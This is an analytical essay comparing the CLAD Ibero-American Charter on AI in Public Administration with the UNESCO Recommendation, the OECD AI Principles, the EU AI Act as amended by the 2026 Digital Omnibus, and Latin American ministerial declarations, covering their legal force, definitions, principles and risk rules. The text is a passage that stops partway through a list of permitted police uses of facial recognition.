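# The CLAD Charter on AI in Public Administration compared with UNESCO, OECD, EU and Latin American texts

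## What each text is, whom it addresses and what force it has

The Ibero-American Charter on Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration (*Carta Iberoamericana de Inteligencia Artificial en la Administración Pública*) is a non-binding set of principles and recommendations on how governments should use artificial intelligence (AI) in their own offices and services. The Latin American Centre for Development Administration (CLAD), an intergovernmental body for public administration, approved it in November 2023. Its examples are mostly ordinary government business, such as deciding who is eligible for state aid, making medical diagnoses, drawing up police patrol zones, looking for patterns of tax fraud by companies and using chatbots to help people through online procedures.

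The CLAD Charter followed work on AI by larger organisations. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, issued its AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Latin American and Caribbean ministers signed a declaration in Santiago, Chile, the month before the Charter. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act when the Charter appeared.

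In the charter's preamble, CLAD cites the work of UNESCO, the OECD and the EU and promises "un paso adicional" (an additional step) in the form of applied guidance that member states can use to build their own strategies and policies. Whether the charter gives a public administration anything it could not already find in the other texts depends partly on what kind of document each one is, because the same sentence binds an agency in a law but only advises it in a declaration.

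### CLAD and its charter

CLAD dates from 1972. It has 23 member countries and one observer, according to the *Declaración de La Habana* (2023), a statement by the delegates to CLAD's annual congress. Most members are Latin American, but Spain, Portugal and Andorra also belong. Member governments send representatives, some fairly senior, to its Directive Council. Spain sent its secretary of state for the civil service to the council's 2019 meeting in Buenos Aires, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Función Pública's *El Centro Latinoamericano para el Desarrollo reúne a representantes de 23 estados* (2019).

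The charter's history also begins in Buenos Aires, where CLAD held its 24th congress in November 2019. The delegates' final declaration mentioned for the first time what AI might offer the region's public sector. Four years later, on 20 November 2023, the Directive Council approved the charter unanimously at its 53rd meeting, as Páez Arenas notes in *Inteligencia artificial en la Administración Pública*, a short paper for Argentina's national institute of public administration. Criado (2024), in *Inteligencia Artificial en el Sector Público latinoamericano*, places that meeting in Varadero, Cuba. That year's CLAD congress opened in Havana the next day, and its delegates welcomed the charter as a qualitative leap. Criado, of the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, knows the text well but is not a disinterested judge of it, because he worked with CLAD during the drafting on a questionnaire to the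 officials in charge of administrative modernisation in each member country.

After the preamble come five chapters:

1. The charter's aims and scope.
2. A definition of AI, a scale of its stages of development, and lists of benefits and challenges for government.
3. Eleven guiding principles.
4. Where AI enters the public sector: national strategies, policies and services, and dealings with people.
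5. A governance framework, with sections on data, risk levels, a public register of algorithms, testing, organisation and staff.

The Spanish text is the one to cite, because the English version, CLAD's *Ibero American Charter on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Service*, contains errors that change the meaning. Where the Spanish preamble refers to the OECD Council's Recommendation on AI, the English has the "Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act (2022)". That is the position EU governments, through the Council of the EU, took into negotiations on the AI Act, so someone reading only the English would think CLAD was drawing on draft EU law there.

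### Have the ministers adopted it?

In the preamble, CLAD writes that the Ibero-American conference of ministers of public administration will adopt the charter at its next meeting ("en su próxima reunión, adoptará la presente Carta"). The conference is separate from CLAD's council and stands politically above it.

It is not clear that the ministers ever adopted the charter. Their twentieth conference took place in Santo Domingo on 25 May 2022, a year and a half before the charter, according to the *Declaración* (2022) of SEGIB, the Ibero-American General Secretariat, which supports the region's summits. There is no known record of a later conference adopting it. The Portuguese version that CLAD (2024) published in mid-2024 still has the sentence about the ministers in the future tense, but this is weak evidence that they had not adopted it, since a translator would probably keep the original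 tense either way. The charter is best described as approved by CLAD's council, with adoption by the ministers unconfirmed.

Earlier charters did get that further backing, so the AI charter looks unfinished beside them. The ministers approved CLAD's *Carta Iberoamericana de Innovación en la Gestión Pública* (2020) at their nineteenth conference, which CLAD organised in Andorra on 8 October 2020. Heads of state and government endorsed the charter on the civil service at their summit in Bolivia in November 2003, according to CLAD's *Gobernanza pública* (2015), a collection of these documents.

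Adoption by the ministers would have made very little legal difference, because CLAD describes application of the charter as voluntary and adoption would not have changed that. But the preamble also leaves it to the ministers to recommend that member states apply the charter, by legislation where necessary. Without that recommendation, a civil servant who wants money or a decree to carry out the charter can cite the council's unanimous approval, but no approval from anyone more senior.

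In November 2026, Ibero-American ministers met in Madrid and agreed to create a regional AI alliance, according to Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026). They also validated two sets of non-binding standards that CLAD and the region's network of data protection authorities had drawn up, one on data protection and the other on identification and interoperability in digital government. These standards are separate from the charter, so validating them did not amount to adopting it.

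### AI in the administration and AI from it

CLAD divides government action on AI into two kinds. AI *in* the administration means measures aimed at the government's own bodies, staff and structures, such as ensuring that civil servants have the skills to manage advanced technology projects. AI *from* the administration means measures aimed at the rest of society, such as choosing which economic sectors to promote through AI. Both kinds may use the same instruments (rules, funding, training, knowledge), but CLAD argues that a government has to distinguish between the two kinds to plan properly and to put the right skills and money in the right place. The charter is mainly about AI in the administration.

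Criado considers the distinction important because he thinks many national policies, strategies and laws concentrate on AI from the administration and do not deal adequately with public bodies as users. He includes the EU AI Act in this criticism, which seems too harsh in the Act's case. Under the Act, a public agency that uses an AI system under its own authority is a "deployer" with legal duties, some of which fall mainly on public bodies. His criticism is more convincing on internal management. The Act gives a ministry little guidance on which unit should lead on AI or how to prepare its staff for the change, while the charter has sections on both.

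The CLAD Charter does not strictly follow its own division either. Its fourth chapter lists what a national AI strategy should contain, and its fifth includes content platforms' recommendation systems among its examples of low-risk systems, although few ministries operate them.

CLAD intends the charter for national, regional and municipal governments, each according to its own laws and practice. The charter makes special mention of the smallest administrations, which have the fewest resources and are closest to citizens. Addressing them is sensible, since small town halls are the least able to write their own AI rules. Yet only a national government can carry out several of the main recommendations, such as creating a national strategy, register of algorithms and supervisory authority. CLAD asks national agencies to work with lower levels of government so that the benefits reach them, but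 it does not give small bodies a shorter list of what to do first.

### The other texts and their legal force

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has the widest backing. According to Páez Arenas, 193 countries adopted it in November 2021. It primarily addresses states but also offers guidance to companies and others who develop or use AI.

By Páez Arenas's count, 42 member and partner countries adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019. The principles are part of a formal Recommendation of the OECD Council, which contains principles for everyone active in AI and further recommendations for governments. The OECD revised the text in 2024.

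The EU AI Act is a regulation that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in 2024. It applies in the 27 member states and imposes duties on those who supply or use AI systems, including public agencies.

The two regional declarations come from a series of ministerial summits on AI ethics that began in Santiago in October 2023 and continued in Montevideo in October 2024 and Santo Domingo in 2026. Eighteen countries were present at the opening in Santiago, according to the Chilean news site La Región Hoy. In the declarations, the ministers mostly address themselves, stating what their governments intend to do. The summits and CLAD have overlapping but different memberships, since Spain, Portugal and Andorra belong to CLAD but lie outside the region the summits cover.

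| Text | Issuer and date | Countries behind it | Addressed to | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charter | CLAD Directive Council, November 2023 | 23 CLAD members | National, regional and municipal governments | Soft law |
| UNESCO Recommendation | UNESCO General Conference, November 2021 | 193 at adoption | States, with guidance for others active in AI | Soft law |
| OECD AI Principles | OECD Council, May 2019 | 42 at adoption | Governments and others active in AI | Soft law |
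| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council, 2024 | 27 EU members | Suppliers and users of AI, public bodies included | Binding law with penalties |
| Santiago Declaration | Ministers and senior officials, October 2023 | 18 present at the opening | The signing governments | Soft law |
| Montevideo Declaration | Ministers and senior officials, October 2024 | Latin American and Caribbean governments | The signing governments | Soft law |

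Soft law is a text that states agree on but that creates no legally enforceable duty, so a citizen cannot sue a ministry for ignoring it and no regulator can punish the ministry. It can still change what governments do, usually because officials copy it into their own documents. In 2023, for example, Argentina's undersecretariat for information technologies approved recommendations for reliable AI. According to Páez Arenas, the undersecretariat adopted UNESCO's principles in them and recognised the UNESCO text as the proposal with the most support among governments.

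Some of the charter's wording sounds firmer than this. Under the charter, member states "crearán" (will create) supervisory bodies, although the words "en su caso" (where appropriate) follow immediately. The delegates in Havana went further and described its governance guidelines as "directamente aplicables" (directly applicable) in the public sector. In EU law, "directly applicable" means that a regulation takes effect in every member state without each parliament having to pass it again. The charter has no such force, and the delegates presumably meant that the guidelines are practical enough to use as they stand.

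Only the AI Act can lead to a penalty, because EU member states have given the Union the power to make law for them. The Act requires them to name authorities that can investigate breaches and impose sanctions. CLAD has no comparable power over its members. UNESCO and the OECD have procedures for producing binding instruments, but in both cases their members chose a recommendation instead. Even under the Act, a public agency might not face a fine, because each member state decides to what extent fines can apply to its own public authorities.

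Two of CLAD's members, Spain and Portugal, are also in the EU. For their administrations, the charter adds no obligations to those in the Act, so it is useful only where it advises on matters the Act leaves open. The other 21 members are outside the EU, so an agency in Peru or Paraguay that wants enforceable rules on AI needs its own legislature to pass them. The charter can serve as a model for that legislation, a use CLAD explicitly invites.

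Montevideo and Santiago each have two declarations named after them. The Montevideo Declaration in the table is the ministers' text of October 2024. An earlier one, dated 10 March 2023, came from AI researchers attending Khipu, a Latin American AI conference, in Montevideo, and the ministers cite this earlier text in the Santiago Declaration. The Santiago declaration of October 2023 is on AI ethics, while the one of November 2024 came from a ministerial conference on the information society. Ministers and senior officials from seventeen countries and territories also met in Cartagena, Colombia, in August 2024, between the Santiago and Montevideo summits. In the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), which MinTIC, Colombia's technology ministry, published, they stressed the importance of the regional process that had begun with the first summit.

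## Principles and administrative guidance: the charter beside UNESCO and the OECD

The charter, the UNESCO Recommendation and the OECD principles are all soft law, so the differences between them lie in their content. An official who already has the other two needs to know what the charter would add. The first difference is how each organisation defines AI.

### What counts as AI

CLAD defines AI as a special and disruptive kind of information technology that works with data and algorithms, generates capabilities and learning "considerado autónomo y/o inteligente" (regarded as autonomous and/or intelligent), and performs tasks usually thought of as human. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) instead describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce a prediction, a text or image, a recommendation or a decision. UNESCO avoids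 a fixed definition, but its description of systems that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour is closer to the charter's.

A simple benefits calculator shows the difference. A programmer wrote all of its rules. An official enters a household's income and size, and the program grants the benefit if the income is below the legal limit for that household size.

Whether the calculator counts as AI under the charter depends on the language version. It uses data and an algorithm to do work that a caseworker used to do. But the Spanish definition pairs capabilities with learning, and the calculator learns nothing, so it is probably not AI under that version. The English version omits learning and requires only "stand-alone and/or smart capabilities" and tasks "usually regarded as human". A program that decides who gets a benefit arguably meets both conditions. What counts as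 a human task also changes over time, since adding up incomes was once a clerk's job and few people would now call it distinctly human.

The OECD test is easier to apply. The calculator turns an input into a decision by following the programmer's rules, without inferring how to do so, and on an ordinary reading it therefore falls outside the OECD definition. The EU AI Act uses almost the same definition, which Cortés Abad (2026) quotes in full in *Gobernar la inteligencia artificial*, and the Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. However, the OECD applies the term "AI" more broadly in its own research. Its 2025 report on 200 uses of AI in government, *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, includes many that rely on "classic rules-based approaches".

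The definition of AI matters less for the charter than one might expect, because CLAD addresses several of its principles to "algorithms and AI" together and proposes a public register of algorithms. The calculator is an algorithm whether or not it is AI. This wider scope is useful because a family wrongly refused a benefit is no better off if the mistake was in a written rule rather than a trained model. Unfortunately, CLAD leaves the meaning of "algorithm" to an annex, so a country that copies the charter into law would have to decide what the word covers.

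### The four maturity levels

CLAD follows its definition with four "niveles de madurez" (maturity levels):

1. Internet AI recommends content by learning what each user likes.
2. Business AI looks for patterns in an organisation's databases to predict behaviour, or generates text, images and video.
3. Perception AI works through sensors, smart devices and neurotechnology.
4. Autonomous AI consists of robots and machines that can decide, create or even feel. CLAD calls this a hypothetical scenario that nobody has yet realised.

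CLAD labels the first two levels weak AI and the last two strong AI.

This scale no longer fits current AI systems well. AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out a series of steps using other software, were in wide use by 2026. Suppose an agent collects an applicant's documents, checks them against three databases and drafts a decision. It is built on text generation, which belongs to the second level. It needs no sensors, so the third level does not apply. It acts with considerable autonomy, which CLAD reserves for the fourth level, but it is not a robot and need not have feelings. CLAD ties autonomy to robots and to machines that surpass people, so its scale has no place for ordinary software that takes several steps without human approval. The OECD definition fits such agents better because it treats autonomy as a matter of degree that varies between AI systems.

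The damage is limited because none of the charter's recommendations depends on a system's level. But despite their name, the levels describe generations of technology, and an agency cannot use them to judge how ready it is. There are better instruments for that. According to the OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, a chapter of the 2025 report, many US federal agencies must assess their own AI maturity and plan how to raise it. UNESCO has a Readiness Assessment for countries.

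### Eleven principles beside ten and five

Seven of the charter's eleven principles have a close counterpart among UNESCO's ten. The OECD covers most of the same topics in five broader principles.

| Charter | UNESCO | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Human autonomy | Human oversight and determination, in part | Human rights and democratic values, in part |
| Transparency, traceability and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability; traceability comes under accountability |
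| Accountability, responsibility and auditability | Responsibility and accountability | Accountability |
| Security and technical robustness | Safety and security | Robustness, security and safety |
| Reliability, accuracy and reproducibility | No separate principle | Robustness, in part |
| Trust, proportionality and prevention of harm | Proportionality and do no harm | Risk management, under accountability |
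| Privacy and data protection | Privacy and data protection | Human rights and democratic values |
| Data quality and integrity | No separate principle | Traceability of datasets, under accountability |
| Equity, inclusion and non-discrimination | Fairness and non-discrimination | Human rights and democratic values; inclusive growth |
| People at the centre, public value and social responsibility | No separate principle | Inclusive growth and well-being, in part |
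| Sustainability and environmental protection | Sustainability | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |
| No separate principle | Awareness and literacy | Advice to governments on skills |
| No separate principle | Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance | Advice to governments on policy |

The principle on data quality and integrity is the most useful of those the charter lists separately. CLAD tells staff who select data and train systems to record where the data came from, use different datasets for training, testing and validation, and review and update the data periodically. An official could easily turn these instructions into a checklist. The English version translates "integridad" as "safety", so readers may mistake a principle about complete and correct data for one about security.

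Reproducibility also matters more to a government than to most companies, because two applicants with identical circumstances should get identical decisions. CLAD calls for systems to give the same results whenever the same conditions recur. The calculator easily meets this standard. A chatbot built on a language model may word its answer differently each time, and sometimes the substance changes too. CLAD does not specify how strictly to apply the principle in such cases. It suggests that systems of doubtful reliability should estimate the probability of error, so that staff can deal with the cases where the harm could be greatest.

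Public value is a standard term in the study of public administration for what government produces for society. Neither UNESCO nor the OECD has a principle built on it. CLAD asks for as much public value as possible in each political community, but this principle gives officials little to act on because it offers no way to measure public value or to choose between, say, a faster service and a fairer one.

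Two of UNESCO's principles have no counterpart in the charter's list. One is awareness and literacy, meaning that the public should understand AI well enough to live with it and question it. The other is governance that involves many groups and adapts as the technology changes. The charter covers both ideas elsewhere, recommending training for civil servants, education at every age, citizen participation throughout a system's life and regulation that can adapt to new systems. The difference is therefore mostly that the charter does not list them as principles, although it also gives public literacy much less attention than staff training.

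CLAD's principle of human autonomy is more of a problem because its title suggests a rule that people supervise machines, while its text guarantees that users always keep control over the data a system uses, the context in which it uses them, and any change to either. It is unclear whether "users" means citizens or the officials operating the system. If it means citizens, the promise is unrealistic, since a taxpayer cannot decide which income records the tax office looks at. The rest of the principle says that AI should strengthen human abilities and leave people as much choice as possible.

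CLAD addresses human supervision only in the charter's fourth chapter, which leaves it to legislatures: national laws should ensure that people supervise AI systems instead of leaving them fully autonomous. UNESCO makes human oversight a separate principle and adds that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. In its 2024 revision, the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The charter has no such provision, which an agency running AI agents would need.

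CLAD also warned about disinformation and devoted a full principle to the environment in November 2023, before the OECD added explicit references to disinformation and environmental sustainability in May 2024. UNESCO had covered both in 2021.

### What UNESCO already asked of public authorities

The most important provision in the UNESCO Recommendation that directly concerns public bodies is the ethical impact assessment, a structured review of what an AI system may do to people and their rights. UNESCO asks governments to set a procedure for these assessments, particularly for public authorities. The assessments should make audits possible and include outside review, and authorities should keep monitoring the systems they use.

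Under its principle of proportionality, UNESCO also says that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal traits). The principle also requires anyone who uses AI to justify using it at all.

CLAD also recommends ethical impact assessments and audits, and it treats social scoring as an unacceptable risk, but it does not mention mass surveillance by name. The charter's advice on assessment mostly repeats what CLAD's members had agreed to at UNESCO two years earlier. It is also less practical, because UNESCO turned the idea into a tool and began piloting it, whereas CLAD tells governments to create their own instruments. UNESCO justifies the tool by saying that it is impossible to write rules for every aspect of AI without stifling innovation. A ministry that wants to follow the charter's advice would do well to start with UNESCO's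 assessment.

### The OECD's later work on government

The five OECD principles contain little specific to public offices. The OECD covered these in separate work, some of it older than the charter. In 2022, for example, it published a study with CAF, the Latin American development bank, on AI in the region's public sector. The 2025 report is the fullest treatment and covers eleven functions of government.

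The OECD found AI most often in public services, justice and civic participation, and less often in tax administration, policy evaluation and civil service reform. Many projects never got past the pilot stage. Strategies were common, but skills, good data and concrete guidance were scarce. The lack of concrete guidance supports CLAD's decision to write applied guidance, although much of the charter is too general to fill the gap.

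The OECD groups its advice under enablers (such as data, skills, money and procurement), guardrails (rules, transparency and oversight) and engagement with the public and staff. Two pieces of this advice have no close equivalent in the charter.

The first is to check whether AI is the right tool. The OECD cites a finding by RAND, an American research institute, that poor understanding of the problem and unnecessary use of AI are two main causes of failed projects. It also cites British guidance that civil servants should be open to simpler technology. CLAD requires AI to serve a legitimate purpose and be proportionate to its context, but it mostly assumes that governments will adopt AI and advises them on how to manage it.

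The OECD also suggests that governments could build up their use of AI in stages, according to their capacity, and that beginners should prefer uses with high benefits and low risks. This advice is probably more helpful to a small municipality than the charter's eleven-part governance framework, in which everything seems equally urgent.

### Guidance on running an administration

The charter's best claim to offer something new lies in its fifth chapter, which covers the internal organisation of government.

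**Data offices.** CLAD recommends units to manage data and oversee their quality. These units would issue guides, track where data came from and how people had altered them, check training data and perhaps award quality certificates. UNESCO's policy chapter on data governance is written for whole countries. The OECD's framework is more detailed than CLAD's recommendation, covering national data strategy, leadership roles and the technical work of each team. The OECD also gives examples to copy, including Brazil's National Data Infrastructure, a set of policies and standards for organising and sharing public-sector data. The charter does name the office to create, which may be enough to get a small government started.

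The CLAD Charter's language is strongest on open systems and independence from vendors. The charter calls for AI infrastructure with open architectures, so that public managers control its development and remain neutral between present and future suppliers. It lists the independence of public authorities from private corporations among the challenges to address, and says that partnerships with companies must leave strategic capabilities in public hands. Neither the UNESCO nor the OECD recommendation addresses vendor independence as directly from a public body's point of view. UNESCO treats monopolies mainly as a market problem, and the OECD calls for co-operation with suppliers and investment in open-source tools.

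CLAD does not explain how to achieve this independence. The charter has no section on procurement, where an agency usually gains or loses that independence. The OECD's 2025 report describes US rules that require protection against lock-in (dependence on one supplier) from the call for bids to the end of the contract. When the contract ends, the agency must keep its rights to the data and to products derived from them. Barcelona's contracts keep data collected from the public in public ownership, even when a private company collects them. Many richer governments also need help with procurement. According to the OECD, only 21 of 36 countries provide central support for buying AI.

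The OECD is also more cautious than CLAD about national infrastructure. Building it can help a country apply its own privacy rules, but may lead to closed systems that make international collaboration harder. CLAD promotes both "autonomía algorítmica" (algorithmic autonomy) and international co-operation without discussing the conflict between them.

CLAD calls for public managers with "hybrid" abilities, who can lead a workplace shared by people and machines and know something about how algorithms work. It also wants the non-technical units in charge of administrative reform to help direct AI policy alongside the digital agencies. This is a sensible organisational point that UNESCO does not make. The OECD comes close by recommending mixed teams of technologists, lawyers, ethicists and policy specialists.

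The OECD says far more about what people should learn. It distinguishes the needs of ordinary staff, leaders, digital professionals and AI specialists, and describes an EU framework of technical, managerial and legal competences. Training is still a weak point. The OECD found that 32 of 36 countries have AI training programmes for government, but only 13 train staff to use AI in public services. Cortés Abad found that teaching on AI was also uneven and generally insufficient in European and North American degree programmes in public management.

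CLAD expects most civil servants to keep their jobs and work alongside AI, while some low-value tasks disappear. It says governments should agree these changes with as much support as possible and make training central. The OECD Recommendation addresses the same issues for all workers and offers more to those who lose out, adding social protection and access to new jobs. UNESCO also has a policy area on labour markets.

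CLAD is more specific than the OECD about monitoring staff. It aims to correct "el control invasivo" (invasive control) of public servants at work by regulating algorithms in every aspect of employment. The OECD mentions labour rights and says that people should know when they are dealing with AI in the workplace, but it does not specifically address surveillance of staff. CLAD gives the subject one line in a list of challenges and does not return to it in the section on public employment. A union could quote that line in a negotiation but would have to write the rules itself.

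The CLAD charter asks governments to care for Spanish, Portuguese and all the region's other languages, and to prevent linguistic imbalances in the development of AI. This is the most regional part of the charter. The OECD Recommendation does not mention languages, but UNESCO's does, mainly as a cultural matter. By 2025 the OECD was also urging governments to make training data representative. Its examples included Latam-GPT, a language model that more than 30 Latin American institutions were developing under Chile's leadership, and Bhashini, India's translation platform for 22 official languages. The CLAD charter names no indigenous language and does not say who should do the work, so a government wanting to serve Quechua or Guaraní speakers would learn more from the Indian project.

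### Does the charter go further than UNESCO and the OECD?

Criado claims that it does, "en algunos aspectos" (in some respects). He calls the charter's principles on public value and on the environment original, and highlights its supervisory bodies and its call for universal design, meaning systems that anyone can use whatever their disability or background. He does not compare the wording of these passages with that of the other two texts.

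Criado's documented part in the drafting is the questionnaire, but some of the charter's vocabulary is also close to his. The charter's stated purpose is "Gobernanza Inteligente" (smart governance), a term that Cortés Abad associates with Criado's earlier work. The charter also uses the phrase "mediada por algoritmos" (mediated by algorithms), which appears in the title of Criado's research project. These similarities suggest that his ideas influenced the text, but they do not show that he wrote any of it, since other scholars in the field use similar language.

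The claim is wrong about the environment, which UNESCO had already made a principle. It is right about public value, though that is the vaguest of the eleven principles. Criado could have made a better case from the passages on data quality, independence from suppliers and surveillance of staff, where the charter says more than the UNESCO and OECD recommendations.

Rastrollo Suárez and Ferraro (2024), in *How to employ artificial intelligence in public administration?*, discuss the charter as part of a study of how Latin American governments have received AI. They identify three tasks for public regulation: resolving the legal and ethical dilemmas of AI, working out how to use it in public decisions, and protecting citizens' rights against new threats. The charter adds most to the second task. On ethics, it largely repeats UNESCO. Since the OECD's 2025 report, even the charter's practical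 advice is rarely the most detailed available, but that advice is in one short document, in Spanish and Portuguese, that the region's governments approved.

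## Duties and remedies: the charter beside the EU AI Act

Suppose a welfare agency receives more applications for a housing benefit than its caseworkers can read, so it buys a system that scores each application. Caseworkers approve most applications with high scores and refuse most with low ones, and one family they refuse was entitled to the money. Because the system learned how to score applications from past decisions, it counts as AI under both the charter and the EU AI Act.

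### The refused family under the charter

CLAD lists public services and benefits among its high-risk uses of AI. It recommends that the agency classify and register such a system as high risk, and assess it before launch and throughout its use. CLAD also says that agencies should explain decisions such as eligibility for government aid in terms anyone can understand, and that these decisions should be "siempre recurribles" (always open to appeal). Under the charter's principle of equity, public authorities should ensure that people can object to an algorithm's decision. People should also be able to get compensation for damage from a wrongful prediction, recommendation or decision.

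The family has a good deal of protection on paper, but all of it is soft law. The charter also leaves out most of what an official would need to set up an appeal, such as who hears it, how long the family has to file it and whether a person must look at the application afresh. General administrative law usually lets people appeal against the refusal of a benefit anyway, so the charter mainly makes clear that a government should not take that right away by automating the decision.

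The charter's English version would give the family less protection than the Spanish. The Spanish principle on transparency lets people appeal against a system's potential effects. The English text renders this as "make use of AI potential effects", which means almost nothing. Its passage on government aid keeps the plain explanation but drops the appeal. Only the principle of equity still mentions "challenging the decisions made by algorithm systems".

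The English list of high-risk uses also has "public utilities" in place of public services and benefits, so a reader would think of water and electricity rather than welfare. A foreign adviser working from the English could reasonably conclude that the charter has little to offer people who claim benefits. In one place the English is stricter than the original, because it uses "must" for the assessment of high-risk systems where the Spanish uses "deberían" (should).

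### The same family under the AI Act

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left most duties in place but postponed many of them. The table sets out each step for a scoring system new to the market.

| Step | Charter (recommended) | AI Act | Date the Act's rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
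| Classification | High risk | High risk (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessment before use | Yes, of ethical and other impacts | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | 2 December 2027 |
| Running the system | Continued assessment | Human oversight, monitoring, records (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Registration | National register of algorithms | EU database (Article 49) | Formally 2 August 2026 |
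| Explanation | Simple, for everyone | On request (Article 86) | Formally 2 August 2026 |
| Appeal | Always | None, but a right to complain to a regulator (Article 85) | 2 August 2026 |
| Compensation | Yes | None | None |
| Penalties | None | Fines, if national law extends them to public bodies (Article 99) | 2 August 2025 |

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A supplier can argue that a listed system is not high risk because it only does minor or preparatory work. That argument fails if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their economic situation. A system that scores benefit applications almost certainly profiles the applicants.

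Under Article 26, the agency must follow the supplier's instructions and put trained staff with real authority in charge of overseeing the system. It must make sure its input data are relevant and representative, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it finds a serious risk. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system on them. The charter has no comparable set of daily tasks.

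The fundamental rights impact assessment comes before first use. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out what the agency has to cover:

- how it will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system may affect
- what harm they might suffer
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the agency will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain

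The agency then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not oblige the agency to abandon a system if the assessment turns out badly, but its requirements are much more definite than the charter's advice on ethical impact assessment. The Omnibus also lets the agency reuse parts of its data protection assessment and requires the EU's AI Office to develop a template. This saves work, though it may also tempt agencies to paste in old text.

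After the refusal, the family can ask the agency for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The agency has to explain only if they ask, whereas CLAD expects it to explain its decisions to everyone. The family can also complain to the market surveillance authority, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended law. The authority can investigate the agency but cannot award the benefit.

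The Act gives the family neither an appeal nor compensation, and the charter goes further on both points. In the EU, people get these from other laws. National administrative law covers the appeal, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows compensation for damage from a breach of its rules. The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. Caseworkers who refuse nearly every application with a low score may well be relying on the score that heavily.

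According to Eduverse, fines for breaching most of the Act's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. This ceiling covers the duties in Article 26 but not the impact assessment in Article 27, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national rules. A ministry has no turnover, and national law may exempt it from fines. An order to stop using an AI system would probably matter more to a public agency than a fine, which only moves public money from one budget to another.

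### What binds a public body in December 2026

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards were late and many member states had not yet set up their authorities.

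The postponement covers the rules on classification, the duties of deployers and the impact assessment. It does not expressly cover registration or the right to an explanation, so both began to apply on 2 August 2026. They probably have nothing to apply to yet, because both depend on a system being high risk and the article that defines high risk is not yet in effect. A cautious agency might register its system and answer requests for explanations anyway, but a family that sued over either would have a difficult case.

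The transition rules for older systems make that case harder still. If the agency starts using its system before December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply only once someone significantly changes the design or, because the system is intended for a public authority, from 2 August 2030 at the latest. Private companies have no such deadline. The family may therefore have to wait more than three and a half years for the Act's protection.

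*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the relevant date is when the first unit of a given model came onto the market. An agency that buys the system in 2028 could still have until 2030 to comply if another agency was using the same unchanged model in 2027. This gives suppliers a reason to get their products into use before the deadline.

Some of the Act already binds the agency. It has had to observe the bans on certain uses of AI since February 2025, and on 2 December 2026 the EU added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The agency must also help its staff learn about AI. Until July 2026 it had to do its best to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, but the Omnibus removed any duty to guarantee a particular level. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*,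 a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the delay did not cover most transparency duties. For example, people must know when they are talking to a chatbot. For the scoring system itself, the GDPR is the most important law in December 2026.

### Risk levels and bans

Criado says the charter's risk levels align with the EU's legislative proposal, and he is largely right about the high-risk list. Both texts include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, public benefits, migration and the courts. CLAD adds health care as a separate item but omits policing, which has its own heading in Annex III. This is odd, since the charter mentions police patrol zones elsewhere. Its list ends with "entre otros" (among others), so police systems could still qualify, but a country that copied the list into law might leave them out.

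CLAD also suggests rating a system by asking whether the agency can reverse the decision, whether it could reach the decision another way, how much that alternative would cost, and whether it is feasible. In the example, the agency can pay the family what it owes them, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Caseworkers could read the applications themselves, but more slowly. These questions would help an agency decide which of its systems to check first. Under the Act, the European Commission considers similar questions when deciding whether to add uses to Annex III, but agencies do not have to ask them. CLAD does not say which answers would move a system from one level to another. It labels the high level "aceptable/no aceptable" without saying who decides whether a system is acceptable.

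The charter's top risk level, extreme risk, is the least carefully drafted. CLAD calls these systems unacceptable and gives facial recognition as an example, but it puts biometric identification, which includes facial recognition, in the high-risk level. As written, the example would cover a pensioner who logs in to a government app with their face. CLAD may have meant to single out live, highly invasive surveillance, since it mentions both features, but the example is not limited to that.

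The same problem affects social scoring. CLAD includes systems that score people by economic status, which any agency that awards benefits to people on low incomes has to consider. On a literal reading, the charter classes the welfare system as both high risk and unacceptable. The Act avoids this by banning social scores only where they lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. An agency can therefore score applicants on their income, but it would risk breaching the ban if it marked them down for something unrelated, such as their behaviour on social media.

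CLAD calls these systems unacceptable, but it only invites governments to pass laws ensuring that nobody can violate people's human rights, rather than asking them to ban the systems.

Article 5 of the Act allows some of what CLAD condemns, but it sets enforceable limits. The police may use live facial recognition in public places for three purposes:

- to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
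- to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to life
- to find suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

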